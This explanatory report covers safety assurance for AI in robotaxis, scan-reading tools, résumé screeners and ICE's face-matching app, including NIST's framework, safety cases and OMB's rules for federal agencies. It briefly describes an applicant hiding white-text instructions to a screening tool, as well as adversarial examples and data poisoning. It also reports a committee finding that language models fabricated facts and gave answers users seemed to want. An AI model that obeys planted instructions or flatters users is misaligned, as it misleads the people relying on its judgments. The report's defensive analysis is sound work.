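# Safety and security assurance for AI in transport, medicine, employment and surveillance

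## Four uses of AI and the meaning of trustworthiness

Safety and security assurance for artificial intelligence (AI) means gathering and checking evidence that an AI system does what its makers claim, causes no unacceptable harm, and withstands attacks. Engineers have long done comparable work on aircraft and medicines. AI complicates this work because much of a system's behaviour comes from patterns in data rather than rules written by a programmer, so an inspector cannot predict that behaviour just by reading the code. In the United States, AI now drives cars, reads medical scans, ranks job applicants and identifies faces, and the rules for these four uses differ considerably.

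### Four systems in use

A robotaxi is a car that carries paying passengers with nobody at the wheel. Software reads the car's sensors, predicts what other road users will do, and steers and brakes accordingly. Waymo, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, provides more than half a million trips a week, according to Popa (2026) in *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions*. Hong (2026) reported in October, in *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion*, that the company operates in 15 American cities.

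In an emergency department, a scan-reading tool may check a patient's head scan for bleeding and, if it finds signs of any, move the scan to the top of the radiologist's queue. By mid-2025, the Food and Drug Administration's public list of AI-enabled medical devices had more than 1,200 entries, about three quarters of them in radiology. The list covers products that companies may sell and does not record how many hospitals use them.

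A résumé screener scores applications, so a recruiter with a thousand of them might read only the top fifty. In a 2025 survey by the Society for Human Resource Management, 43 percent of organisations reported using AI for personnel tasks, up from 26 percent a year earlier. The figure includes employers that use AI only to write job advertisements, so the share using it to rank people must be smaller.

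Agents of Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) use a face-matching app called Mobile Fortify on their phones. An agent points the phone at a person's face, and the app searches government databases for a match. Those databases hold more than 1.2 billion face images, according to Bloomberg Government's *DHS Face-Scanning App Pulls From 1.2 Billion‑Image Database* (2026). ICE had used the app in the field 100,000 times by February 2026, according to a count by the magazine WIRED, cited in the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *ICE launches new facial recognition app to identify people*. Local police are starting to get a similar app, and its likely users are officers in a federal partnership that covers around 1,300 police agencies, according to Michigan Public's *Some local police have access to an ICE facial recognition app* (2026).

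### The model and the system around it

A model is the component that has learned from data and turns an input into an output, such as a photograph into a list of likely matches. The system is the model together with the sensors, other software and staff around it, and the procedures the staff follow. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that develops measurement methods and technical guidance, calls AI systems "socio-technical" in its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2023), meaning that their risks and benefits depend partly on who operates them, for what purpose, and in what social setting.

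Mobile Fortify shows why the distinction matters. The Japanese company NEC supplies the matching technology, according to Biometric Update's *ICE facial recognition app Mobile Fortify powered by NEC*. A different agency, Customs and Border Protection (CBP), owns and operates the models, and ICE's app displays the results. The government's entry for the app, reproduced on the website DHS AI Explorer, states that ICE "did not train, test, or evaluate" those models. It also gives 20 May 2025 as the date the app went into operation and lists testing before deployment as still in progress.

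If NEC or CBP had excellent test results, those results would still describe a model only under the conditions of the test, perhaps with a traveller standing still in front of a fixed camera. An agent's phone on a dark street takes worse pictures. Procedures differ too. CBP does not treat a match as proof of identity and checks identity documents when a match is in doubt, according to civil-liberties groups in EPIC's *Coalition Letter on ICE Mobile Fortify* (2025). An agency that skipped this check would have a less safe system, even with the same model.

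A system's operational domain is the set of conditions that engineers have designed and tested it for, such as certain roads, patients or lighting. In November 2026 California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from one domain, the state's freeways, after several drove into construction zones, but the cars went on carrying passengers on surface streets.

The gap between model and system can be even wider for résumé screeners. A vendor may build its product on a general-purpose model, which is a large model, like those behind chatbots, that a developer trains on broad data and others adapt to many tasks. The developer may not know that anyone uses the model to rank job applicants.

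### Trust and trustworthiness

Trust is people's willingness to rely on a system, while trustworthiness is the set of properties that justify relying on it. People can trust a chatbot because it writes fluently, even if it is often wrong, and they can refuse to ride in a car that drives better than they do.

Debates about AI policy often conflate the prediction that people will not adopt AI they distrust with the judgement that nobody should deploy AI until it deserves trust. Surveys and sales figures can support or refute the prediction, but they cannot settle the judgement. NIST comes close to merging the two when it writes that managing risks will enhance trustworthiness "and in turn, cultivate public trust". Managing risks may have that effect, but the public can rarely inspect the properties that make AI trustworthy, and if adoption were the only goal, effective advertising might achieve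 it as well as rigorous testing.

The prediction also has little force where the person at risk is not the customer. A pedestrian at a crossing can't choose a human driver over a robotaxi, as a passenger can. The employer buys the résumé screener, and a rejected applicant may never learn that it exists. Someone whom an immigration agent scans on the street has not adopted the technology. Their distrust puts hardly any commercial pressure on the makers, so an argument for protecting these people has to rest on the judgement.

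### Safety, security and the checking of evidence

Safety is freedom from unacceptable harm, whether the harm comes from a failure or from normal operation. For example, a face-matching app that works perfectly can still harm a lawful protester if an agent uses it to track them.

Security is the ability to withstand people who try to make a system fail, leak or misbehave. A robotaxi that misreads a work zone has a safety problem, whereas one that is fooled by a road sign a prankster has altered has a security problem. Ordinary test driving is unlikely to reveal the security problem because few people on ordinary roads try to fool the car. A job applicant who hides instructions to the screening software in white text on a white page is attacking that software in much the same way.

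Validity is the degree to which a system measures or predicts what its makers say it does. Assurance is the gathering and checking of evidence that a system has the properties claimed for it. An audit is narrower than assurance, since it only checks a system or organisation against stated criteria, and either the owner or an outsider can do it. The value of an audit therefore depends on its criteria. A hiring tool could be useless at finding good employees and still pass an audit that only compares how often it selects men and women.

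### NIST's seven characteristics

NIST's voluntary framework covers every sector and sets out four functions for managing risk (govern, map, measure and manage). Its chapter *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) lists seven characteristics of a trustworthy system.

The system should be valid and reliable. Validation means confirming, with objective evidence, that a system meets the requirements of a specific intended use. Reliability means performing as required, without failure, for a given time under given conditions. A screener that always gives the same résumé the same score is reliable in one respect, but it is not valid if the score tracks whom past managers liked to interview rather than who does the job well. NIST includes accuracy under this heading and says that accuracy figures should come from realistic test sets and count both false positives (a healthy scan that the tool flags)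 and false negatives (a bleed that it misses).

A trustworthy AI system should be safe, which for NIST means that under defined conditions it does not endanger "human life, health, property, or the environment". This is narrower than the definition of safety above. It suits cars and scanners but covers a lost job or a wrongful detention poorly. The characteristics further down the list cover most of the harms in hiring and policing.

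NIST next pairs security with resilience. A resilient system returns to normal operation after an unforeseen mishap. Security includes resilience and adds protection against attack. The attacks NIST considers include adversarial examples (inputs crafted to fool a model), data poisoning (tampering with a model's training data) and theft of the model or its training data.

A system is transparent to the extent that people who deal with it can get information about it and its outputs. Accountability means that someone answers for those outputs. It requires transparency, because an applicant can hardly contest a score without knowing that there was one.

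NIST distinguishes transparency, explainability and interpretability by what each can help a user understand. Transparency concerns what happened in the system, explainability concerns how it reached a decision, and interpretability concerns why it did so and what the output means for the user. A radiologist might know how a tool reached its decision, by weighing the brightness of small regions of the image, and still not know why it flagged this scan or whether the flag means "probably bleeding" or "look again".

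Privacy-enhanced systems protect people's freedom from intrusion and their control over facts about themselves. AI makes this harder because it can infer private information that people never disclosed.

The last characteristic is "fair – with harmful bias managed". NIST distinguishes bias in institutions and society, in data and computation, and in how people read a system's output, and notes that each can arise without intent to discriminate. It adds that reducing bias does not by itself make a system fair. For example, a hiring test could produce balanced results across demographic groups and still exclude applicants with disabilities who cannot use it. The wording of this characteristic may change, because NIST is revising the framework and the White House told it in July 2025 to remove references to diversity, equity and inclusion, misinformation, and climate change.

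NIST draws "valid and reliable" as the base for the other characteristics because it regards this one as a necessary condition of trustworthiness. A doctor has no reason to rely on a tool that misses half the bleeds in the scans it reads, even if it encrypts patients' data, its design is public, and it misses bleeds equally often in men and women. But validity is not enough, and NIST also considers accurate but opaque systems undesirable. It draws accountability and transparency as a column beside the others, since it is hard to tell whether an opaque system has any of the other properties.

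The characteristics can also conflict. Suppose a hospital wants to train a tool to recognise a rare condition but has scans from only forty patients. To protect their privacy, it removes their ages and medical histories and blurs details that might identify them. With so few cases, the model needed those details, and it now misses the condition more often. More generally, NIST notes that when data are sparse, techniques that protect privacy can reduce accuracy, which in turn affects fairness. It says that analysis can reveal such a trade-off but not determine how to resolve it, and it leaves the choice of measures and thresholds to human judgement.

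### What a usable standard contains

The seven characteristics therefore do not amount to a test that a system could pass or fail. A standard, in the sense that matters here, is an agreed document saying what must be shown and how. It is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it. To be usable it needs six parts, which a tool for reading head scans can illustrate:

1. The claim. "Flags bleeding in head scans of adults in emergency departments" is something a person could check. "Accurate" is not.
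2. The measure, such as the share of real bleeds that the tool flags and the share of healthy scans that it flags by mistake.
3. The threshold, or how good is good enough: 95 bleeds in every 100, say.
4. The evidence. How many scans, from which hospitals, and had the developers already used them in training?
5. Who checks it: the maker, an auditor whom the maker pays, or a regulator.
6. What follows from failure, which might be a warning, a repair or withdrawal from use.

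Real arrangements often lack one or more of these. In the Waymo case the claim, the checker and the consequence are clear. Popa reports that the freeway ban stays until the company gives the DMV enough evidence that its cars detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road situations, but gives no figure for how much is enough. Waymo had already stopped freeway rides in May 2026 after similar incidents, filed a software recall covering 3,871 vehicles, and resumed the rides in late July. In November its cars were driving into work zones again. The missing figure matters because the evidence that supported the July return, whatever it was, did not show that the problem was gone.

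Mobile Fortify's weak point is timing, because the app put people at risk before anyone had completed the checks. The government classes it as high-impact AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with serious effects on rights or safety. The Department of Homeland Security, ICE's parent, reported 35 such uses in law enforcement for 2025, according to Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026). Agencies had until April 2026 to bring high-impact uses up to a set of minimum practices or stop them, the trade publication FedScoop reported, but ICE was already using the app before it had finished assessing the app's impact.

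Some critics would object even if all six parts were in place. The coalition that wrote to ICE said the agency's use of face matching in the field would be "just as disturbing" even if the technology were 100 percent accurate. EPIC and the other signatories reject the claim that agents should be able to identify anyone they point a phone at, so no threshold would resolve their objection.

Four views dominate the debate over what to require. Supporters of demonstration before deployment think a developer should show that a system is safe enough for a stated use, with evidence others can check, before exposing the public to it. Supporters of voluntary standards and risk management think organisations should identify and reduce risks throughout a system's life under flexible guidance such as NIST's, because fixed legal requirements would suit many uses badly and soon go out of date. A third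 group would rely on existing law and liability. It argues that courts and regulators can already penalise negligence, defective products and discrimination, and that new approval requirements would delay systems that do good. Advocates of civil-rights protections want enforceable rights for the people on whom these systems are used, and bans on some uses however well the technology performs.

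## The case for demonstrating safety before deployment

The demand for proof of safety before deployment comes from safety engineering, the discipline of finding out how aircraft, reactors and railway signals could hurt people and designing them so that they rarely do. The strongest argument for this approach is its safety record. At the 2022 accident rate, a person who took an airline flight every day would go about 25,000 years before a fatal accident, according to the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025).

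A committee of the National Academies, which advise the US government on science and engineering, studied machine learning (training models on data) in systems whose failure can injure people. It found that machine-learning researchers seem ready to enter such fields "without carefully examining all the risks", and that some systems have reached the public before anyone ensured that they were safe. The committee wants makers to have to show that their system is safe enough before it comes into "broad use", instead of relying on investigations after accidents. It compares this with medical research, where a review board must approve an experiment on people before it starts and checks it again as it proceeds.

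A company that discovers its self-driving car's weaknesses on public streets is in effect experimenting on pedestrians who have not agreed to take part, and compensation cannot help those who die. The cars in a fleet also run the same software, so a flaw that a test track could have exposed is present in all of them, whereas a bad human driver endangers only the people near one car. But proving safety takes time, and if the new system is safer than the old one, people will also die because of the delay.

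In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration generally gets involved early in the development of an aircraft's safety systems, while the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration more often gets involved near the end of a car's development. The committee's proposal would bring car regulation closer to aviation's approach.

### Ninety-seven percent and one in a billion

The best image-recognition model cited by the National Academies committee misclassifies 3.0 percent of pictures in ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs that researchers use to compare models. Safety-critical systems are commonly expected to have an error rate of one in a billion. The committee concludes that existing machine-learning methods cannot close this gap on their own.

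The two numbers are hard to compare directly. The 97.0 percent comes from a 2019 paper, while the report describes the field as of the end of 2024. The paper also counted a picture as correct if the right label was among the model's five best guesses. The first number is a share of photographs. The report gives no unit for the second, but engineers usually state such targets per hour of operation. For example, *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (Bosch, Kazman and colleagues, 2026) describes an architect of driver-assistance software who works to a target of one failure in 100 million hours.

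The gap is no smaller when both rates are expressed per hour. If a car's model examines ten images a second and misreads 3 percent of them, it makes more than 1,000 mistakes an hour. Most are harmless, because another image arrives a tenth of a second later. But for the car to have only one dangerous failure in a billion hours, no more than about one in a trillion of these mistakes can cause such a failure. A newer model with a tenth of the errors would still make more than 100 mistakes an hour.

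One in a billion, however, is a target for the most dangerous systems. Safety standards grade systems by "safety integrity level", from 1 to 4. The committee suggests that traffic lights might need level 1 and an airliner's electronic flight controls level 4. Khlaaf and West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, give the corresponding failure rates for equipment that acts only on demand, such as an emergency shut-off. Level 1 equipment may fail on up to 1 in 10 demands, and level 4 equipment on no more than 1 in 10,000. A component that failed 3 percent of the time could therefore meet the level 1 rate. The committee's contrast is fair for a car that must detect pedestrians, but it would be too harsh if applied to every use of machine learning.

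### Building a reliable system from an unreliable part

Safety engineers don't expect the model to achieve a failure rate of one in a billion. They assume that it will make mistakes and design the rest of the system to catch them or limit the damage. In a robotaxi, for example, the model might fail to notice someone crossing the road at night.

The engineers begin with a hazard analysis. They list the ways the car could hurt someone, trace the causes of each, and estimate its risk from how often it would happen and how bad it would be. Where the risk is too high, they add a safeguard and assess the remaining risk. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a woman walking a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car's software had classified her at different moments as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, which delayed the braking. A good hazard analysis would list an unstable classification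 as a cause of late braking, and the safeguard might be a rule that the car slows down for any large object in its path, however the software classifies it.

Next the engineers define the operational domain and divide it into scenarios, such as turning right across a pedestrian crossing in the rain. They set an error target for each scenario, with stricter targets where a mistake would do more harm. This differs from usual practice in machine learning. Thomas Dietterich, a member of the committee, says in *Making Machine Learning Safer in High-Stakes Settings* (Frueh 2025) that machine-learning researchers generally look at average accuracy, while safety engineers worry about the worst case. An average can hide poor performance in less common conditions. If nine tenths of the test images show daylight and the rest show night, a model that is right 99 percent of the time by day but only 79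 percent of the time at night still scores 97 percent overall.

The car must also detect when it has left the conditions it was designed for, but a camera-based fog detector, for example, will sometimes be wrong too. Hospitals have a similar problem with scan-reading tools. A tool trained at a university hospital can perform worse at a hospital with many military veterans, or on images from a different manufacturer's scanner, and there may be no sign of this on the screen.

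Redundancy means giving the system more than one way to detect the same hazard. A car might have radar or lidar (which measures distance with laser light) in addition to a camera, so that it can still detect a pedestrian when the camera fails.

Uncertainty estimates allow the rest of the system to act more cautiously when a model is likely to be wrong. They help only if they are calibrated, meaning that answers given a 99 percent chance of being right are right 99 percent of the time. Some methods produce a set of possible labels, with a stated probability that the true label is among them. The set might contain only "pedestrian" for a clear image, and "pedestrian", "cyclist" and "road sign" for a blurry one.

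Finally, the car needs a fallback. If it cannot identify what is ahead, it can slow down, take more images as it gets closer, and keep well away from anything that might move. If that fails, a simpler backup program can stop the car. The fallback depends on the earlier steps, because a model that assigns high confidence to a wrong answer will not trigger it.

### Redundancy and shared causes

A little arithmetic shows both the power of redundancy and its main weakness. Suppose a car has six checks for pedestrians and each misses 3 in every 100. If the misses are independent, the chance that all six fail together is 0.03 multiplied by itself six times:

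0.03⁶ ≈ 0.0000000007

That is about 7 in 10 billion. Six mediocre detectors seem to have made an excellent one.

Now suppose that a tenth of each check's misses have a cause that defeats all six at once. Perhaps the developers trained every check on the same images, which included hardly any people in wheelchairs. The chance of a shared miss is then:

0.1 × 0.03 = 0.003

The whole system misses at least 0.3 percent of pedestrians, about four million times the rate in the first answer. A seventh check with the same blind spot would make no difference. To get back to a miss rate of one in a billion, no more than about one miss in 30 million could have a shared cause, and engineers would have to collect an enormous number of misses to verify that.

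So the assumption of independence needs its own evidence. Different kinds of sensor help, because radar can work in conditions where a camera fails. Having different people and tools build each part may also help. A telecommunications architect told Bosch and colleagues that when AI writes both a program and its guardrails, a separate AI system should write each, because otherwise "you test what you implemented and not what you should".

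Extra checks also cause extra false alarms. If any one of the six checks can trigger the brakes, and each independently raises a false alarm in 1 percent of cases, the car will brake for no reason in nearly 6 percent of cases, and another car may then hit it from behind.

### Claim, argument and evidence

A safety case is a structured, written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Consider a driverless shuttle on a university campus:

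- Claim: on this two-mile loop, in dry daylight and at no more than 10 miles an hour, the shuttle will stop before it hits someone who walks into its path, except in a stated and very small share of cases.
- Argument: the shuttle could hit the person only if both its camera and its lidar missed them, if the brakes failed, or if they stepped out too close for it to stop. Each of these is rare enough that together they stay within the stated share.
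- Evidence: trials with dummies, brake inspections, records of how often the two sensors missed the same object, and a survey of places where parked vans hide people from view.

The argument shows which evidence supports which part of the claim, so a critic can challenge a particular step. For example, a critic might object that the dummies were all of adult height, so the trials provide little evidence about small children. Safety engineers call such a challenge a defeater. The shuttle's makers must then run more trials, change the design, or narrow the claim to places without children.

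UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products from the American safety organisation UL, applies this method to a whole vehicle. It requires the maker to produce a safety case that covers design decisions, risk assessments, testing and safeguards, and that supports each claim with evidence and reasoning. The maker must update the case as the product changes. The standard also calls for an assessment by someone independent of the design team. It lists many hazards and pitfalls for developers to consider, but sets no maximum crash rate and prescribes no particular road test.

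ISO/PAS 8800, which the International Organization for Standardization published in 2024, focuses on the AI in a road vehicle. Developers who follow it derive requirements for the AI component from the vehicle's hazards, specify and check the data they use, test the component, and argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. It also covers monitoring once the vehicle is on the road. The two documents fit together because a safety argument for a pedestrian detector can form part of the argument for the whole car. Neither specifies how much risk is acceptable.

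### Who decides what is safe enough

Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, thinks engineers should not settle that question alone. Khlaaf and West write mainly about military AI, but much of their argument applies more widely. A safety case shows that a system meets a target, which has to be set separately. They criticise Google DeepMind for proposing to use safety cases to set targets, because this lets the developer choose how much risk other people must bear.

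Khlaaf and West base their model on the work of Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped found modern risk analysis. Starr suggested that the risk from nuclear power should be no higher than the ordinary risks of daily life, which he put at about 100 deaths a year per million people. He thought that in a democracy, experts should estimate the risks, and elected representatives and regulators should decide which to accept. Khlaaf and West want public bodies to set limits for AI in the same way, one use at a time, and they admit that this can take years or decades.

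They also reject average human performance as the limit, because AI fails in different and less predictable ways. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University and the principal author of UL 4600, has made a related argument about cars, notably in *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2022). He holds that a lower average crash rate is not enough if the technology shifts risk onto vulnerable people or drives in ways that would count as negligent in a human. Few parents would call a fleet safe if it halved total road deaths but killed more children outside schools.

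Koopman's version seems more workable for cars. The alternative to a robotaxi is usually a human driver, so comparing the two is hard to avoid, and a regulator can require robotaxis to be safer on average while also limiting particular harms. Limits that are too strict can also hold back a useful technology. The National Academies committee points out that aviation might not exist if the Wright brothers had not accepted far more risk than any airline passenger would today. The comparison with robotaxis is imperfect, though, because the Wright brothers were risking their own lives.

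### What researchers still need to supply

Engineers cannot yet do all of this well with machine learning. The National Academies report identifies four abilities a model needs to fit properly into a safety-critical system.

- Uncertainty quantification: the model should attach a reliable estimate of doubt to each individual answer, so that low uncertainty really does mean high accuracy. Methods exist for simple labels, but engineers still improvise when the answer is complex, such as the future paths of every cyclist at a junction.
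- Traceability and explanation: when the system makes a mistake, engineers should be able to trace it to particular training data or to a departure from the operational domain. One model that distinguished bears from dogs turned out to be relying on snow in the background.
- Competence modelling: the model should detect when an input is beyond what it has learned. An X-ray tool should flag signs of a new disease and not force them into a familiar category. This is hard because a model tends to learn only the features that its training task required, and the new disease may differ in some other feature.
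- Robustness: the model should stay accurate under a known range of disturbances, such as rain, glare or deliberate tampering.

Mathematical proof could in principle replace some of the testing, but the committee found that verification methods were orders of magnitude behind the perception models that engineers use. Researchers were mostly trying the methods on small networks and datasets of tiny images.

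The committee was even more doubtful about general-purpose models. It liked their versatility and thought they could help people work with machines, for instance by translating plain-language requirements into a form that software can check. But the models' size made it virtually impossible to trace an output to its cause. They also made up facts, gave answers that users seemed to want, and could be manipulated. The committee judged that their performance fell short of safety standards and that language models were "not yet ready to be used in safety-critical applications".

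That was a judgement on the models of 2024, and today's models are far more capable. Greater capability probably means fewer mistakes, but engineers cannot infer from it where a model's competence ends or which mistakes remain. In interviews that Bosch and colleagues conducted in March and April 2026, a driver-assistance architect said that "we don't have the tools or methodologies to have assurance cases" and that the methods were two, three or four steps behind deployment. The architect was one of 18 interviewees in a study mainly about AI in software development, so this is an informed opinion and not a survey of the car industry. The architect proposes planning evidence collection across the next four or five software releases, because an argument about one release may not hold for the next.

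### Evidence that comes only with use

Some of the evidence needed to demonstrate safety cannot be gathered before deployment. Engineers can test a novelty detector on objects they held back from training, but the result predicts performance on the road only if those objects resemble the unexpected ones the vehicle will encounter. The National Academies committee says that nobody can check this in advance.

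The committee therefore asks for work after release as well. Makers should detect new kinds of object, collect data on them, and retrain and retest the model. They should report crashes and near misses to an independent, publicly funded body, which would analyse the causes and publish its findings. "Design is never finished", in the words of Dietterich (2025), in *Can We Make Machine Learning Safe for Safety-Critical Systems?*

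This weakens the demand for proof before any deployment, but the committee's wording, "broad use", allows a release in stages: first a test track, then a few cars with trained drivers on a few streets, then more cars and more streets. At each stage, the maker would have to provide enough evidence of safety to justify exposing the next group of people. A regulator could apply that rule even though some of the evidence comes only with use, provided it was willing to stop the expansion when the evidence was bad.

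### Safety cases as paperwork

One objection is that the maker writes the safety case and wants the product approved. Its team may therefore collect evidence that the product is safe, ignore contrary evidence, and produce a long document that few people read critically.

In 2006 a Nimrod, a British military aircraft, caught fire in mid-air over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft's safety case had missed the dangers it was meant to find. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the people responsible had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades, and so had treated the safety case as a paperwork exercise.

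Khlaaf and West reply that safety engineers have long known about this bias and use defeaters to counter it. They worry more about AI developers who borrow the term "safety case" without the discipline behind it, which could win approval for systems with only a "veneer of safety". Their reply is sound, but a biased author can also choose weak defeaters. It is safer to give some of the work to other people. The National Academies committee wants a separate team to specify and collect the test data. For cars, it suggests something like a driving test in front of a qualified observer, in varied light and weather, with experts changing the scenarios regularly so that makers cannot design for the test. These measures cost money and need competent officials. Without them, a regulator that requires a safety case may get a document that does little more than promote the product.

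### Harms that are not physical

The other objection is that these methods suit harms such as collisions and overdoses but not unfair job rejections. The National Academies committee limits "safety" to physical harm and excludes fairness and privacy from its report, although it says both deserve serious attention.

Khlaaf and West note that engineers can also set out claims, arguments and evidence for goals other than safety, in a document called an assurance case. For example, an employer could claim that its résumé screener does not reject qualified applicants from one group more often than those from another, and a critic could look for defeaters. The shared-cause calculation is also useful here. If six screeners all learned from the same company's past hiring decisions, their agreement about an applicant is weak evidence that they are right.

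Evidence of errors is harder to get in hiring than in transport. People usually notice a crash, but an employer seldom learns how a rejected applicant would have performed, so nobody can just count the wrongful rejections. Who bears the errors also matters. Wrongly rejecting 3 percent of qualified applicants might be less tolerable if nearly all of those wrongly rejected are over 50. Managers in the same company may also disagree about who is a good employee, whereas engineers can readily agree on what counts as a collision. An assurance case for a hiring screener would first have to define a good employee, and safety engineering offers no method for doing so.

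## The case for voluntary standards and risk management

An employer has to decide what makes a good employee before anyone can test a hiring screener, and no legislature can make that decision for every job. Supporters of voluntary standards think most questions about AI risk are like this. They want each organisation to use shared guidance to find and reduce the risks of its own systems.

The best argument for voluntary standards and risk management is that the tolerable number of errors depends on the use. Bisconti and Galisai (2026), in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union*, point out that the same miss rate could be acceptable in software that moderates online posts and unacceptable in a tool that helps diagnose patients. The tolerable rate can even differ between two hospitals with the same tool. A bleed that the software misses might wait twenty minutes for a human reader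 in a hospital where a radiologist works through the night, but six hours in one where nobody reads scans until morning. A single national threshold would be needlessly strict for the first hospital or too lax for the second.

AI also changes faster than legislation. A vendor may update a model several times a year, and approval of one version is weak evidence about the next. NIST (2026) announced a mathematical proof, modelled on Gödel's incompleteness theorems, which it says supports securing AI systems by continuous monitoring and updating. An organisation that already monitors its systems can respond to a change within days.

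Buyers can also make a voluntary standard effectively mandatory without a law. SOC 2 is a voluntary standard for auditing how a service company protects its customers' data. Once large corporate buyers began to demand a SOC 2 report before signing a contract, suppliers had little choice but to get one. A hospital group or a transit agency could use its buying power in the same way.

### A hospital follows the framework

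NIST's framework divides the work into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. It doesn't prescribe a format for the paperwork, but each function naturally produces a document. For example, a hospital considering whether to buy the tool that checks head scans for bleeding would have a document from each function.

Under "govern", the hospital decides who is responsible for AI. Its policy might let the chief medical officer approve a tool and let any senior radiologist switch it off. The main documents are this policy and an inventory of every AI system in the building. Without the inventory, a department could start using a tool that nobody else knows about.

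"Map" means describing the setting and who could be harmed there, which produces an impact assessment. While writing it, the staff might notice a danger that the vendor's accuracy figures do not show. The tool moves flagged scans to the top of the queue, so a patient whose bleed it misses waits longer than they would have without the tool. The hospital may then decide not to buy it.

"Measure" produces a test report. The hospital runs the tool on its own past scans and compares the results with what its radiologists eventually found. If one head scan in ten shows a bleed, 400 scans will contain about 40 bleeds. Suppose the tool catches 38 of 40, or 95 percent. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from about 83 to 99 percent, so the report should give that range as well as the 95 percent figure.

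"Manage" means deciding what to do about the risks and writing a treatment plan. The hospital might require a radiologist to read every unflagged scan within an hour, review the misses each month, and suspend the tool if they exceed an agreed number. When the vendor updates the model, the staff measure again.

The plan also has to cover incidents, but guidance on them is still limited. More than 400 people discussed the subject at a NIST workshop in May 2026. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", a term NIST now uses for AI) lists areas for further work, including how to collect evidence, how to share information about incidents, and which duties fall to developers, deployers and users. For now, a hospital has to settle these questions in its contract with the vendor.

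A hospital that did all this would know far more about its tool than one that relied on a sales brochure. But it would have chosen its own threshold, checked its own work and decided for itself what to do if the tool failed, so another hospital could follow the framework just as faithfully and accept twice as many missed bleeds.

### ISO/IEC 42001 and the profile for infrastructure

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities, risk assessments, internal audits and corrections an organisation uses to control its AI. An outside body can inspect and certify these arrangements.

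The certificate covers the organisation's management, not the performance of any particular product. In *Closing the AI Trust Gap*, Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues (2026) compared ten instruments for governing AI and found that none required evidence that a system benefits the people it serves. A company could satisfy ISO/IEC 42001, follow NIST's framework and pass the European Union's assessment for high-risk systems, and still sell a product of no measurable use. In the hospital's case, an auditor would check that somebody had measured the miss rate and accepted it, but the standard does not specify what the rate should be.

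More specific guidance could narrow the gap. NIST writes "profiles" that adapt its framework to a particular field, and in April 2026 it began one for critical infrastructure, which covers energy, water and transportation, according to ANSI's *NIST to Develop Profile for Trustworthy AI in Critical Infrastructure* (2026). The concept note, *Trustworthy AI in Critical Infrastructure Profile* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026), gives examples of features that would make autonomous vehicles more trustworthy: several kinds of sensor, redundant safety systems, and fail-safe controllers that always respond to the same input in the same way.

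A transit operator could put such features into its contract for a driverless shuttle. Sheh and Stanley want the profile to help operators explain their requirements to suppliers, which would help a town that runs buses but has no AI engineers. The profile would also bring NIST's guidance closer to the safety engineering favoured by those who want proof before deployment. So far NIST has published only the two-page note, in which it asks readers for examples of use, points of confusion and gaps in existing guidance.

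The revision of the main framework has produced fewer visible results. The concept note still refers readers to the 2023 text and gives no date for a new one. NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017), a topic page the agency last updated on 30 September 2026, still lists the framework, now under that heading.

### The government's rules for itself

The federal government has run the closest thing to a large trial of this approach, on its own agencies. The Executive Office of the President's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), better known as memorandum M-25-21, sets out the rules. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees agencies' spending and management, issued it.

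The memo is binding, but each agency classifies and tests its own systems, reviews the tests and can exempt itself from particular requirements. The trial is therefore relevant to the central claim that organisations can be left to manage their own risks under shared rules. Its conditions favoured success, because agencies had a deadline and an order to switch off systems that fell short, and a company that adopts NIST's framework has neither.

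The strict rules apply to high-impact AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a "legal, material, binding, or significant effect" on rights or safety. OMB presumes that many uses qualify when the AI plays that part in a decision, including these:

- Transport: systems that control traffic or physical transit, and the movements of vehicles that could seriously injure people.
- Medicine: the medical functions of devices, and the diagnosis, risk assessment and treatment of patients.
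- Employment: screening, hiring, pay, promotion and dismissal in federal jobs.
- Surveillance: face matching and other biometric identification by law enforcement, identifying suspects, tracking people's locations and monitoring social media.

The memo covers only agencies' own use of AI, not private robotaxis or companies' résumé screeners, and it excludes national security systems. OMB director Russell Vought, who signed it on 3 April 2025, noted that it creates no rights or obligations for the public, so someone harmed when an agency ignores the memo cannot rely on it in court.

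An agency with a high-impact system must follow seven minimum practices. It must test the system under realistic conditions before deployment. If the vendor will not share the model or its data, the agency can query the system and study its answers. It must write an impact assessment covering the system's purpose, data, costs and likely effects on civil rights. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system must review the assessment, and a named official must sign to accept the risk. The agency must then monitor the system, train its operators, provide human oversight, offer people a human review or appeal where appropriate, and take feedback from users and the public.

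Agencies can avoid the requirements in several ways. An official can record in writing that a use presumed to be high-impact does not meet the definition. Small, short pilots are exempt if the agency's chief AI officer certifies them. That officer can also waive a practice for a particular system if following it would increase overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer must report each waiver to OMB within 30 days and renew it every year, and the agency must publish a summary.

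Agencies had 365 days, until 3 April 2026, to document the practices or stop using the system.

### What agencies had done by April 2026

FedScoop contacted 28 agencies about the deadline while reporting *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*. The Department of Veterans Affairs, which runs hospitals, had 90 high-impact AI uses in operation, including tools that help review colonoscopies and breast exams. It had filled in all nine compliance fields for each, and had retired four uses or moved them back to pre-deployment. The Department of Labor reported that it had paused or ended every use that fell short. Its one remaining high-impact use was a tool that removes personal details from documents.

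NASA also said it had complied, but its inventory showed that monitoring procedures were unfinished and nobody had completed the independent review. The State Department retired one use and listed no appeal process for its other two.

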